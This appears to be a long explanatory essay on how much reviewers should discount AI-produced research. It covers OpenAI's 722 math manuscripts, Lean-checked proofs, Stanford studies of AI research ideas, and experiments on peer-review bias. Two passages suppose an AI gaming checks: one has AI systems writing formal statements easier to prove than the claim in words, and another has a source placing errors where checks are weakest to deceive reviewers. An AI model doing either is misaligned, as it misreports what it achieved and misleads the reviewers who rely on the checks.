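Some faults can survive repeated readings of the code. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), AI models from two families read 81 faulty pieces of scientific code sixteen times in total. Depending on the set-up, they missed 7 or 19 of the faults in every reading. Two raters judged that for most of these, the written description didn't settle what the code should have done, so comparing the two more carefully might not have exposed the faults either.

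## Mathematical results with and without machine-checked proofs

Experts need time to read an experiment's code and can still miss its faults. Mathematicians can check a proof more strictly by writing it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that a computer can test whether every step follows from earlier ones. In October 2026, OpenAI published several hundred AI-written results, some with Lean proofs and some without. They all came from one source, so a reader who trusts only the results with Lean proofs is responding to whether a computer can check them rather than to where they came from.

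### What OpenAI published

OpenAI announced the release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, each built around one main result. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), so about 156 have one and 216 don't. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative put the share without full verification at about 50%, perhaps because the representative was counting manuscripts instead of main results.

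OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. A day later it withdrew three of them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had broken the central argument of one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI says its own audit found the error, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, says the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims.

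Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but that only counts mistakes found so far. thezvi argues that the proofs must be fairly reliable, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found more by now. This would be more convincing if they had read most of the manuscripts. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

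A reader has good reason to treat results with a Lean proof separately from those without one. Suppose 90% of the main results are correct, including every one with a Lean proof. All the mistakes must then be among the 58% without one, so about 17% of those are wrong. A reader who applied the overall error rate of 10% to a result without a Lean proof would trust it too much.

Two of OpenAI's manuscripts claim to prove versions of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, apparently without machine-checked proofs. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker, and one manuscript claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8, while the other claims that none has a real part above 11/12. Quanta Magazine's *AI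 Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have examined this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, said he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, but *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) notes that he and others were still reviewing it in late October.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. If all the zeros have a real part of 1/2, none can have one above 7/8, so both of OpenAI's claims are true even if its own proofs have gaps. A reviewer who had rejected the manuscripts would have been wrong about the theorem but could still have been right about the argument.

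Other doubts have little evidence behind them. When Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results, the reply described it as a serious hallucination, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). This doesn't refute the result, because a model can label a conclusion implausible even when it can't follow the proof.

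### What a Lean check establishes

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof against basic axioms of logic. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

Alpöge's proof was an extreme test of this approach, because nobody could read it. Claude's attempts at a readable version ran to over 250,000 pages, so he published only 17 million lines of Lean, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, declared the proof correct. Their statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints, deals with four things that could have gone wrong:

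| Possible problem | What the communities did |
|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't really the Riemann hypothesis | Used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| The code doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| The code proves a different theorem | Two separate tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
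| The checker has a bug, or the code interferes with it | Several independent checkers examined an inert copy of the proof |

Half of this work concerned the statement, because Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same as a claim in words. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a careless formula can turn a hard claim into an easy one. A theorem might also assume conditions that nothing satisfies, and then even a correct proof establishes nothing. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, the page for a library of conjectures written in Lean, invites people to fix incorrect formal statements.

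Lean also lets users add axioms, and a proof is only as reliable as the axioms it uses. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked which axioms Alpöge's theorems depend on, according to ilSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo*. Mathlib already had a vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis. For a less famous problem, someone may have to write the statement from scratch and then have a specialist read it.

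A correct proof of the right statement may not be new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had instead found existing papers that the person running a website about these problems had missed. A check also doesn't explain why a theorem is true, as the number theorist James Maynard pointed out about Alpöge's proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved after the check.

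### Why the discount depends on checkability

In the earlier example, 70% of human papers and 40% of AI papers were sound, and a review that passed 80% of sound papers and 40% of unsound ones left a gap of 25 percentage points between them. Suppose the starting rates stay the same, but a check that passes 95% of sound papers and 2% of unsound ones replaces the review. These pass rates are also invented. Out of 1,000 papers of each kind:

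| | Sound and passed | Unsound and passed | Share of passed papers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 665 | 6 | 665 / 671 = 0.99 |
| AI papers | 380 | 12 | 380 / 392 = 0.97 |

The gap falls from 25 percentage points to 2. At the earlier rate of one rating point per 25 percentage points, the justified discount falls from 1 point to 0.08.

The general formula is easier to read in odds:

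odds that a passed claim is sound = starting odds × (pass rate of sound claims ÷ pass rate of unsound claims)

The ratio in brackets is 2 for the review and 47.5 for the stricter check. The stricter check raises the odds for human papers from 7:3 to about 111:1, and for AI papers from 2:3 to about 32:1. The human odds are still 3.5 times the AI odds, as they were at the start, but there are now only about 9 mistakes per 1,000 accepted human papers and 31 per 1,000 accepted AI papers. Once a check is this strict, doubling the ratio roughly halves the gap between these error rates.

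The source stops mattering completely only if no unsound claim can pass, or if the starting odds and the pass rates are the same for both classes. For most purposes it stops mattering before either condition is met. A journal that wanted to be 95% sure of a result would accept both papers in the table, but someone planning to build a safety system on the theorem might still care about the difference between 9 and 31.

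The gap can return if the check is less reliable for AI papers. Suppose AI systems more often write a formal statement that is easier to prove than the claim in words, so that 10% of their unsound claims pass instead of 2%. An AI paper that passes then has a 0.86 probability of being sound, and the gap is back to 13 points. An expert could close most of it by reading the formal statement, without looking at the proof.

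A machine check can also matter more than whether a human or an AI wrote the proof. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, when Alpöge released his proof, mathematicians were still working through a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Once Lean had checked Alpöge's AI-assisted proof, a reader who cared only about correctness had better reason to trust it than Masullo's, even though nobody had read Alpöge's in full.

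### When an argument replaces trust in its author

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, gave a general account of this in a 2007 essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks and give no reasons, it makes sense to believe the geologist. Yudkowsky explains why with a causal diagram:

truth of the claim → quality of the arguments for it → expert's belief

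True claims tend to have better arguments, and experts tend to believe claims that have good arguments. The geologist's belief is therefore evidence about arguments we haven't heard. Once we know how good the arguments are, her belief adds nothing, because it was connected to the truth only through them. The arguments "screen off" the authority:

P(claim is true | arguments, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | arguments)

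By the same reasoning, if a reader can assess an argument in full, it shouldn't matter whether a person or an AI produced it. Yudkowsky accepts that readers can rarely do this completely. He would still give an expert a little extra weight, because an expert is more likely to know about counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and because judging a single step can take years of experience.

A paper about an experiment is much further from meeting the condition, so knowing its source still helps the reviewer judge the code, data and discarded runs they can't see.

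Lean meets the condition in an unusual way. No person could assess 17 million lines, so readers rely on the checkers instead of the author, and the checkers apply the same rules to everyone. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* gives the example of a mathematician who receives a letter from a stranger in the Indian city of Erode. She might need hours to find out whether a proof in ordinary prose was brilliant or nonsense, but if the stranger had written it in a suitable computer language, a program could check the logic for her.

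When a proof has not been machine-checked, its source often decides whether anyone reads it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Here the source probably helped the papers, because OpenAI has a record of solving hard problems. In September, according to The Next Web, OpenAI told reporters that a model had settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, before it had published the proof. At that point, most readers had only the company's record to judge the claim by.

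### Which claims deserve a discount

If reviewers discount AI work because they expect hidden errors, the size of the discount should depend on the kind of claim:

| Claim | What a reviewer can check | Expected discount |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a Lean proof and a vetted statement | Nearly everything that bears on its truth | Almost none |
| A score from code and data that anyone can rerun | The score, but not what the authors tried and left out | Small for the score, larger for the conclusion |
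| A theorem with only a written proof | Every step, given a specialist and enough time | Moderate, and larger if the proof is long or unclear |
| An experiment without code or logs | Whether the account is plausible | Close to the full difference in base rates |
| A judgement that a result is important | Nothing that would settle the matter | Depends on what the reviewer thinks such sources tend to work on |

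The order in the table isn't fixed. A short written proof may be easier to check than a lot of code, and logs make an experiment easier to check, as they did for the auditor tested by Luo and colleagues. A source that wanted to deceive reviewers would also put its errors where the checks were weakest.

OpenAI's release contains claims from both ends of this range. Besides the theorems, it includes the claim that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. He expects most of the theorems to hold up but won't take the company's word for how it got them, a distinction that someone who simply disliked AI mathematics would have little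 reason to make.

The effort behind a result is some evidence of its importance, even though anyone in the field can read the theorem and form their own opinion of how much it matters. A mathematician who spends two years on a problem presumably thinks it deserves the time, whereas OpenAI's model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on the average result. Several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area and found only seven relevant. A reviewer could therefore fully accept a Lean proof and still reasonably expect the theorem to matter less because an AI chose the problem.

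### A test for beliefs about correctness

To test whether beliefs about errors cause the label gap, researchers could show reviewers some theorems with Lean proofs and some that had only passed ordinary review, tell half of the reviewers that an AI had written them, and ask how likely each theorem was to be true. On the figures above, the reviewers told about an AI should give estimates 25 percentage points lower than those who assume a human author for the reviewed theorems, and 2 points lower for the checked ones. If the gap is equally large for both, beliefs about errors are an unlikely explanation.

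The test doesn't distinguish accurate beliefs from outdated ones, because a reviewer who is too pessimistic about AI should also be reassured by a strict check. It can fail altogether if she is pessimistic enough:

| Share of AI papers she believes are sound | Gap after ordinary review | Gap after the strict check |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25 points | 2 points |
| 10% | 64 points | 15 points |
| 1% | 80 points | 67 points |

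A reviewer who starts at 1% would show nearly the same gap for both kinds of theorem, and researchers could easily mistake her for someone who is prejudiced. To avoid this, they would need to ask reviewers what they believed about AI papers beforehand and how much they trust Lean, since a reviewer who has never heard of Lean may see a Lean certificate as just another claim by the authors.

The size of the gap may also depend on what reviewers are asked, because an overall score combines correctness with importance, clarity and whatever else the reviewer cares about. If the gap disappeared when reviewers estimated the chance that a theorem was true but remained in their overall scores, something other than doubts about correctness would have to explain it. That could be prejudice, but it could also be a belief that AI results matter less or a wish for an author who can answer for the work.

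Mathematicians reacted in October and November as one would expect if their doubts about AI proofs came from beliefs about errors. The Lean community accepted Alpöge's proof within a day, although he worked for an AI company that had just gone public, while experts urged caution about OpenAI's unchecked results. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, given how sceptical mathematicians are of AI. But nobody rated the same theorems blind, and the two releases differed in many other ways. Some of the opposition also had little to do with errors. The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and called the publication of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power, an objection that would apply even if every proof had passed a Lean check.

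## Research ideas rated before and after they were carried out

A Lean check can show within days whether doubts about a theorem were justified, but most research has no equivalent. The nearest substitute is to rate a proposal, have someone carry it out, and see how well the rating predicted the result. Reviewers would be right to use an AI label if it made their ratings predict results better than blind ratings do, and misled by it if it made them predict worse. Two studies by a team at Stanford University cover only the blind ratings in this comparison.

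### Ideas on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 specialists in natural language processing to propose one project each. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) proposed projects on the same topics. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. The researchers took one set of 49 AI ideas from the top of the system's own ranking, and Si picked a second set of 49 by hand. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling the AI ideas from the human ones.

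Next, 79 reviewers wrote 298 blind reviews, scoring the ideas from 1 to 10. The average novelty score was 4.86 for human ideas, 5.62 for the AI ideas the system selected itself and 5.78 for the hand-picked AI ideas. The AI ideas' lead in novelty was significant whether the researchers counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Overall scores were closer, at 4.69, 4.83 and 5.32 respectively. On these scores, the hand-picked ideas were significantly ahead of the human ones in two of the three tests, but the system's own selection was not significantly ahead in any.

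The specialists may not have submitted their best ideas. Most came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

### The same ideas as finished papers

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas, 19 from humans and 24 from AI. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether it came from a human or an AI. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

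| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | Extra fall for AI ideas | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if an idea's source had no effect on how far its score fell. The evidence that scores for AI ideas fell further is fairly strong, but the evidence that AI ideas ended up worse than human ones is weaker. With one average score per project, the final difference in overall scores is not significant (p = 0.175). It becomes significant if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but four or five reviews of the same paper are not really independent.

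Reviewers who scored the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the experiments had shown such improvements. They also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs that hardly any of the proposal reviewers had mentioned.

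Some AI ideas also called for work that couldn't be done in three months. One included a plan to have native speakers of several languages judge the results, which a reviewer had praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer of the paper criticised the lack of human evaluation. Human evaluation was replaced in six AI ideas and no human ones, but Si and colleagues found that ratings of AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of human ideas when those six were excluded. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist.

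Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, also found that untested ideas can look better than tested ones. They gave a judge 26 pairs of ideas, each with a version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. Reading only the text, the judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs.

### How large a deduction would have helped

The AI ideas scored 0.79 points higher overall than the human ones before anyone carried them out, and 0.56 points lower afterwards. To predict the final difference from the blind scores, a forecaster would have had to deduct the sum, 1.35 points, from every AI idea. To predict the final scores themselves, the forecaster would also have had to deduct 0.63 points from every idea, AI or human, because human ideas fell by that much.

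A reviewer who knew the source and applied such a deduction would have made a better forecast than one who didn't know it. But the 1.35 figure is unreliable elsewhere. Its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way, and it comes from the same 43 projects it corrects, so it was bound to fit them.

Luck may also have inflated the deduction. The AI ideas that people carried out had an average blind score of 5.38, higher than the average for either full set of AI ideas from 2024. When scores are noisy, high-scoring ideas have usually had some luck, and new reviewers will tend to rate them lower. If we use the smaller AI leads from the full 2024 comparison and assume that the other ideas would have turned out equally well, the deduction is 1.19 points for the hand-picked ideas and 0.70 for the system's own selection.

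The right deduction also depends on how far the forecaster trusts the blind scores. Within each group, they said almost nothing about which projects would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. A forecaster who ignored the scores and predicted the average result for each source would put AI ideas only 0.56 points below human ones. In general:

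deduction = 0.56 + 0.79 × weight on the blind score

The weight is how many points her forecast rises for each extra point in the blind score. It is 1 if she takes the scores at face value and 0 if she ignores them. Much of the 1.35-point deduction would therefore correct for relying too heavily on the blind scores.

Si and colleagues collected no labelled ratings, so their study can't show whether knowing the source would have improved reviewers' forecasts. Reviewers might have taken 1 point off the AI ideas, or 4, or added some because they expected AI ideas to be original. The study also covers only research on prompting and a single AI system, which ran on a model that is now more than two years old. The AI supplied ideas and people carried them out, which is nearly the reverse of the Agent statement that Leysen and colleagues tested.

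A more recent comparison suggests that the deduction also depends on who does the rating. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), student teams wrote 70 short research proposals, about half of them with AI help. Human reviewers gave both kinds nearly the same overall scores, while GPT-4.1 rated the AI-assisted ones higher. Nobody carried out the proposals, so we can't tell whose ratings were more accurate, but the same deduction wouldn't suit both the human reviewers and GPT-4.1.

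### Comparing blind and labelled ratings

To find out whether labels help, researchers could ask one group to rate each proposal blind and a comparable group to rate it with a true statement of its source. Other people would then carry out the projects, and the researchers would fit this equation to the results:

outcome = a + b × blind rating + c × labelled rating + d × AI

The variable AI is 1 if a project's idea came from an AI and 0 otherwise. Regression, the standard method for fitting such equations, finds the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that minimize the total squared error.

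In this invented example, human projects turn out exactly as the blind reviewers predicted, while AI projects do 2 points worse on average. The last three columns give the ratings of three possible groups of reviewers who know the source:

| Project | Blind rating | Outcome | Useful discount | Excessive discount | Noisy discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Human B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
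| AI A | 8 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| AI B | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| AI C | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| AI D | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Fitting the equation separately for each group gives these coefficients (*a* is 0 every time):

| Labelled reviewers | b (blind rating) | c (labelled rating) | d (AI) | Average squared error of their AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful discount | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive discount | 0 | 1 | +2 | 4 |
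| Noisy discount | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Reviewers with a useful discount take more off the AI projects that will do badly. Their ratings predict the outcome perfectly, so the blind rating and the source have no weight in the equation. Reviewers with an excessive discount also know which projects are weak, but they rate every AI project 2 points too low, and the positive *d* adds those points back. Reviewers with a noisy discount take off the right amount on average but from the wrong projects. Their ratings have no weight in the equation, which predicts the outcome from the blind rating, minus 2 points for an AI project.

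The size of the errors alone is misleading. Noisy reviewers have a smaller average error than excessive ones, but an editor could correct the excessive reviewers' ratings completely by adding 2 points to each AI project's rating. The blind ratings have an average squared error of 5 on the AI projects, so even the excessive discount is more accurate than no discount. An editor who ignored the labelled ratings and subtracted 2 points from each AI project's blind rating would have an average error of 1.

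If labelled reviewers took exactly 2 points off every AI project, the equation couldn't be solved, because the blind rating and the source would fully determine the labelled rating. Researchers would then have to leave out the blind rating. A *d* of zero would mean the deduction was the right size, a positive *d* that it was too large, and a negative *d* that it was too small.

Real ratings are far noisier than these. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues found that two halves of the reviewers agreed on whether an idea belonged at the top or the bottom only 56.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With ratings this noisy, the labelled rating would usually get some weight in the forecast even if reviewers ignored the label, because two opinions predict better than one. A second blind group would solve this problem. If the labelled ratings improve the forecast no more than a second set of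 blind ratings would, reviewers are gaining nothing from the label.

Such an experiment would also be expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per project. Halving their margin of error would take about four times as many projects and cost more than $450,000, not including reviewers' pay.

### What counts as a good outcome

The Stanford follow-up measured outcomes by another set of reviewers' scores. That makes sense for conference organisers who want to know which proposals will become papers they would accept, but the scores can't show whether the results are correct. If both sets of reviewers like the same fashionable topics, the early ratings will look more accurate than they are.

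Reviewers' standards could also change between the two ratings. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate a set of seven ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each set contained six AI ideas and the same human idea. The human idea's average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance. Individual researchers' ratings of it moved much more. Their test–retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean that each person's rating stayed the same relative to everyone else's. One person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise.

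Between the two occasions, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the AI system to the researchers' tastes, and the average rating of its ideas rose by 0.29 points. They conclude that the gain disappeared once they subtracted the change in the repeated idea's rating. But the corrected estimate ranges from a loss of 0.77 points to a gain of 0.45, so the gain could still be real.

A general change in standards can't explain why ratings fell further for AI ideas than for human ones in the Stanford study, since it would have affected both. But it could easily distort a comparison of labels. If researchers collected blind ratings in spring and labelled ratings in autumn, and reviewers became stricter in between, the labelled ratings would be lower even if the label had no effect. Blind and labelled reviewers should therefore rate the proposals over the same period.

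Researchers could also measure whether other scientists take up an idea, but uptake, like citations, may reflect the prejudice they want to detect. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists with recent preprints to judge AI hypotheses about the questions in their own papers. The 6,749 scientists who responded rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to adopt it.

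Frequently cited scientists were less willing to adopt the AI hypotheses, although they did not rate them lower in quality. Bao and colleagues attribute this to dislike, which would be prejudice in the sense used here. But senior scientists with full research programmes may turn down good ideas from anyone, and the study included no human hypotheses to test this.

Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. They considered these hypotheses less novel but more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt them. This could be due to vanity, or to knowledge, because many of them had presumably tested their own hypothesis for the paper and knew how it turned out.

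Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, judges an idea by whether researchers later published something like it. Jiang had Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, generate 200 ideas. For half of them it could look up papers from before June 2023, and for the rest it had only the name of a topic. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for close matches and gave each idea the score of its best match:

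score = 0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if the paper appeared at a leading conference

Ideas without a match scored 0. Of the ideas generated with access to earlier papers, 81% had a match and the average score was 0.30, compared with 42% and 0.12 for the others. An AI judge rated the two groups almost equally. Among the ideas generated with access to papers, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29), while those it rated more feasible tended to score higher.

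This may help explain why reviewers overrated the AI ideas at Stanford. In the 2024 study, overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and barely with feasibility (0.10). If novel ideas fail more often, reviewers who reward novelty will overrate whichever source produces more novel ideas. But Jiang's study used an AI judge and included no human ideas, so this explanation is tentative.

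The score has weaknesses as a measure of quality. Jiang acknowledges that it favours ideas in popular lines of research and that a good idea nobody pursued gets 0. The median score of the ideas generated with access to papers was 0.403, and a conference paper earns 0.4 before anyone cites it, so a typical score mostly reflects a decision by reviewers. The model's training data also ran until December 2023. Jiang treats the six months after the cutoff as a safety margin, but they make the problem worse, because the model may have read some of the papers it is credited with anticipating.

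### Ratings that make themselves come true

One advantage of Jiang's method is that the ratings of the AI's ideas could not affect the matching papers, because the researchers who wrote those papers never saw the ideas. In ordinary research, ratings can affect how the work is done. Suppose two proposals are equally promising and blind reviewers would give both a 6, but the AI label lowers one to a 5. A laboratory gives the proposal rated 6 to its best student for a year and the other to an intern for a month. The intern's paper turns out worse, which makes the 5 look like an accurate forecast.

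The regression would be misleading in the same way, because the labelled rating would predict the outcome. Adding the blind rating to the equation wouldn't help, since the two proposals had the same one. The effect can continue after publication if readers skip low-rated papers, which then get fewer citations. And if a laboratory drops the low-rated proposal, there is no outcome to study. An outcome test limited to accepted papers has the same problem.

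Random assignment removes this link. The researchers in the Stanford study could not choose the highest-rated ideas, they all had the same deadline and hourly pay, and they didn't know whether an idea came from a person or an AI. A study that added labelled ratings would need to hide both those ratings and the ideas' sources from the researchers carrying out the ideas.

Even this design left some differences. Researchers spent an average of 113 hours on human ideas and 94 on AI ideas. Prejudice against AI can't explain this gap, because the researchers didn't know where their ideas came from. The AI ideas may have needed less work, or the people assigned to them may have had less time by chance, in which case the ideas didn't get an equal chance. Of the 66 people who started, only 43 finished. Si and colleagues report that one project ended because the idea was too vague and that the other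 people left for personal reasons. If a frustrating idea made some of them more likely to leave, the finished projects would be better than a random sample.

Existing papers can't go through this process again, but researchers could choose some at random and rerun the code or repeat the experiments. The selection would have to include papers that reviewers had rejected because of the AI label.

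## Reviewers who search harder for flaws

If an AI label makes a reviewer suspicious, she may read the paper for longer, find more faults and give it a lower rating, without taking anything off for the source itself. The AI reviewers that Leysen and colleagues tested hardly searched for faults under any label, so their experiment can't show how strong this effect is in people.

Suppose a paper has 8 minor flaws, such as an unclear definition or a missing comparison, and a reviewer who reads for *t* hours finds this share of them:

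share found = 1 − exp(−0.1*t*)

In other words, each hour she finds roughly a tenth of the flaws that are left. The rate is invented. If she takes off half a point per flaw, the paper's score depends on how long she reads:

| Hours | Share of flaws found | Flaws found | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 45% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 70% | 5.6 | 2.8 |

The same paper loses about 0.8 points more when a reviewer searches for flaws for six hours instead of three. An editor who sees only the list of flaws can't tell that the reviewer searched longer, because a paper with 14 flaws would lose just as much after a three-hour search.

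This matters most when papers compete for places at a conference. If only AI-labelled papers get the six-hour search, they will lose places to papers with just as many flaws.

An AI label could also make reviewers search less. A reviewer who expects an AI paper to be worthless might reject it after ten minutes, having found fewer flaws than a blind reviewer would, so we can't tell from a low score alone whether she searched more or less.

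### How people treat unwelcome results

The best evidence that suspicion changes how people search comes from experiments that showed them results they didn't want to see. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 guest reviewers of a behaviourist psychology journal to judge a short report of an invented experiment. The experiment tested whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop, a claim that behaviourists rejected. All the reviewers got the same introduction and methods. Some saw data that supported the behaviourist view, while others saw the same graph with the labels of two curves swapped, so that the data contradicted it.

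Mahoney received 67 reviews. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers gave the methods an average of 4.2 when the results were welcome and 2.4 when they were unwelcome.

The manuscript also contained a mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. It described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results table showed twelve children. Of the reviewers who received welcome results, 25% pointed this out (3 of 12), compared with 71% of those who received unwelcome results (10 of 14). In the model above, the second group would have to search more than four times as much to produce this difference. But so few reviewers took part that the difference is only just significant, and those who liked the paper may have seen the mistake and let it pass.

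Reviewers searching harder for this mistake can't easily explain the ratings. To account for the whole difference of 1.8 points, each reviewer who noticed it would have had to take almost 4 of the 6 points off the methods rating. Another group read mixed results with a discussion that interpreted them as evidence against behaviourism. About 29% of that group reported the mistake, hardly more than in the group with welcome results, yet they rated the methods only 2.7 on average. They may have found other faults or simply trusted the paper less.

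Emerson, Warme and colleagues ran a larger trial, summarised in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010). They sent 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a clinical trial report, one with a positive main finding and one with no difference between treatments. The researchers had planted five subtle errors in each version, according to Science News' *Journal bias*. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one. The methods sections were identical, but reviewers scored them 7.53 in the no-difference version and 8.24 in the positive one.

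Under the model, reviewers of the report that found no difference searched about twice as hard. They still missed more than four in five of the planted errors.

Reviewers can also give lower ratings without listing more faults. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that science graduate students rated research reports more highly when they agreed with the results, and that the effect was larger in students with stronger beliefs. According to *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students’ Reasoning*, the students did not criticise the reports they disagreed with more harshly. Koehler concluded that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly when they agree with its results, but become sceptical when they disagree.

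*Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post, describes Koehler's second study, for which Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied. Each respondent judged an imaginary telepathy experiment. Koehler varied the result and the quality of the methods, for example whether the experiment's judges were blind. Both sides preferred experiments that supported their own view. In their written comments, the parapsychologists criticised good and bad experiments about equally, so counting complaints would have been a poor way to measure how many real flaws they had found.

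Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, asked 54 students to judge 14 short arguments about issues such as the death penalty, while a computer recorded how long each argument stayed on the screen. On five of the seven issues, students spent significantly longer reading the arguments they disagreed with and rated them as weaker, often about half as strong. On the other two, neither reading time nor ratings differed significantly. When students later had three minutes to write down their thoughts on one conclusion per issue, they wrote more objections if they disagreed with it.

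The extra time the students spent is good evidence that people work harder on arguments they dislike. But the arguments contained no errors for the students to find, so it is unclear whether that time went into spotting real weaknesses or inventing objections.

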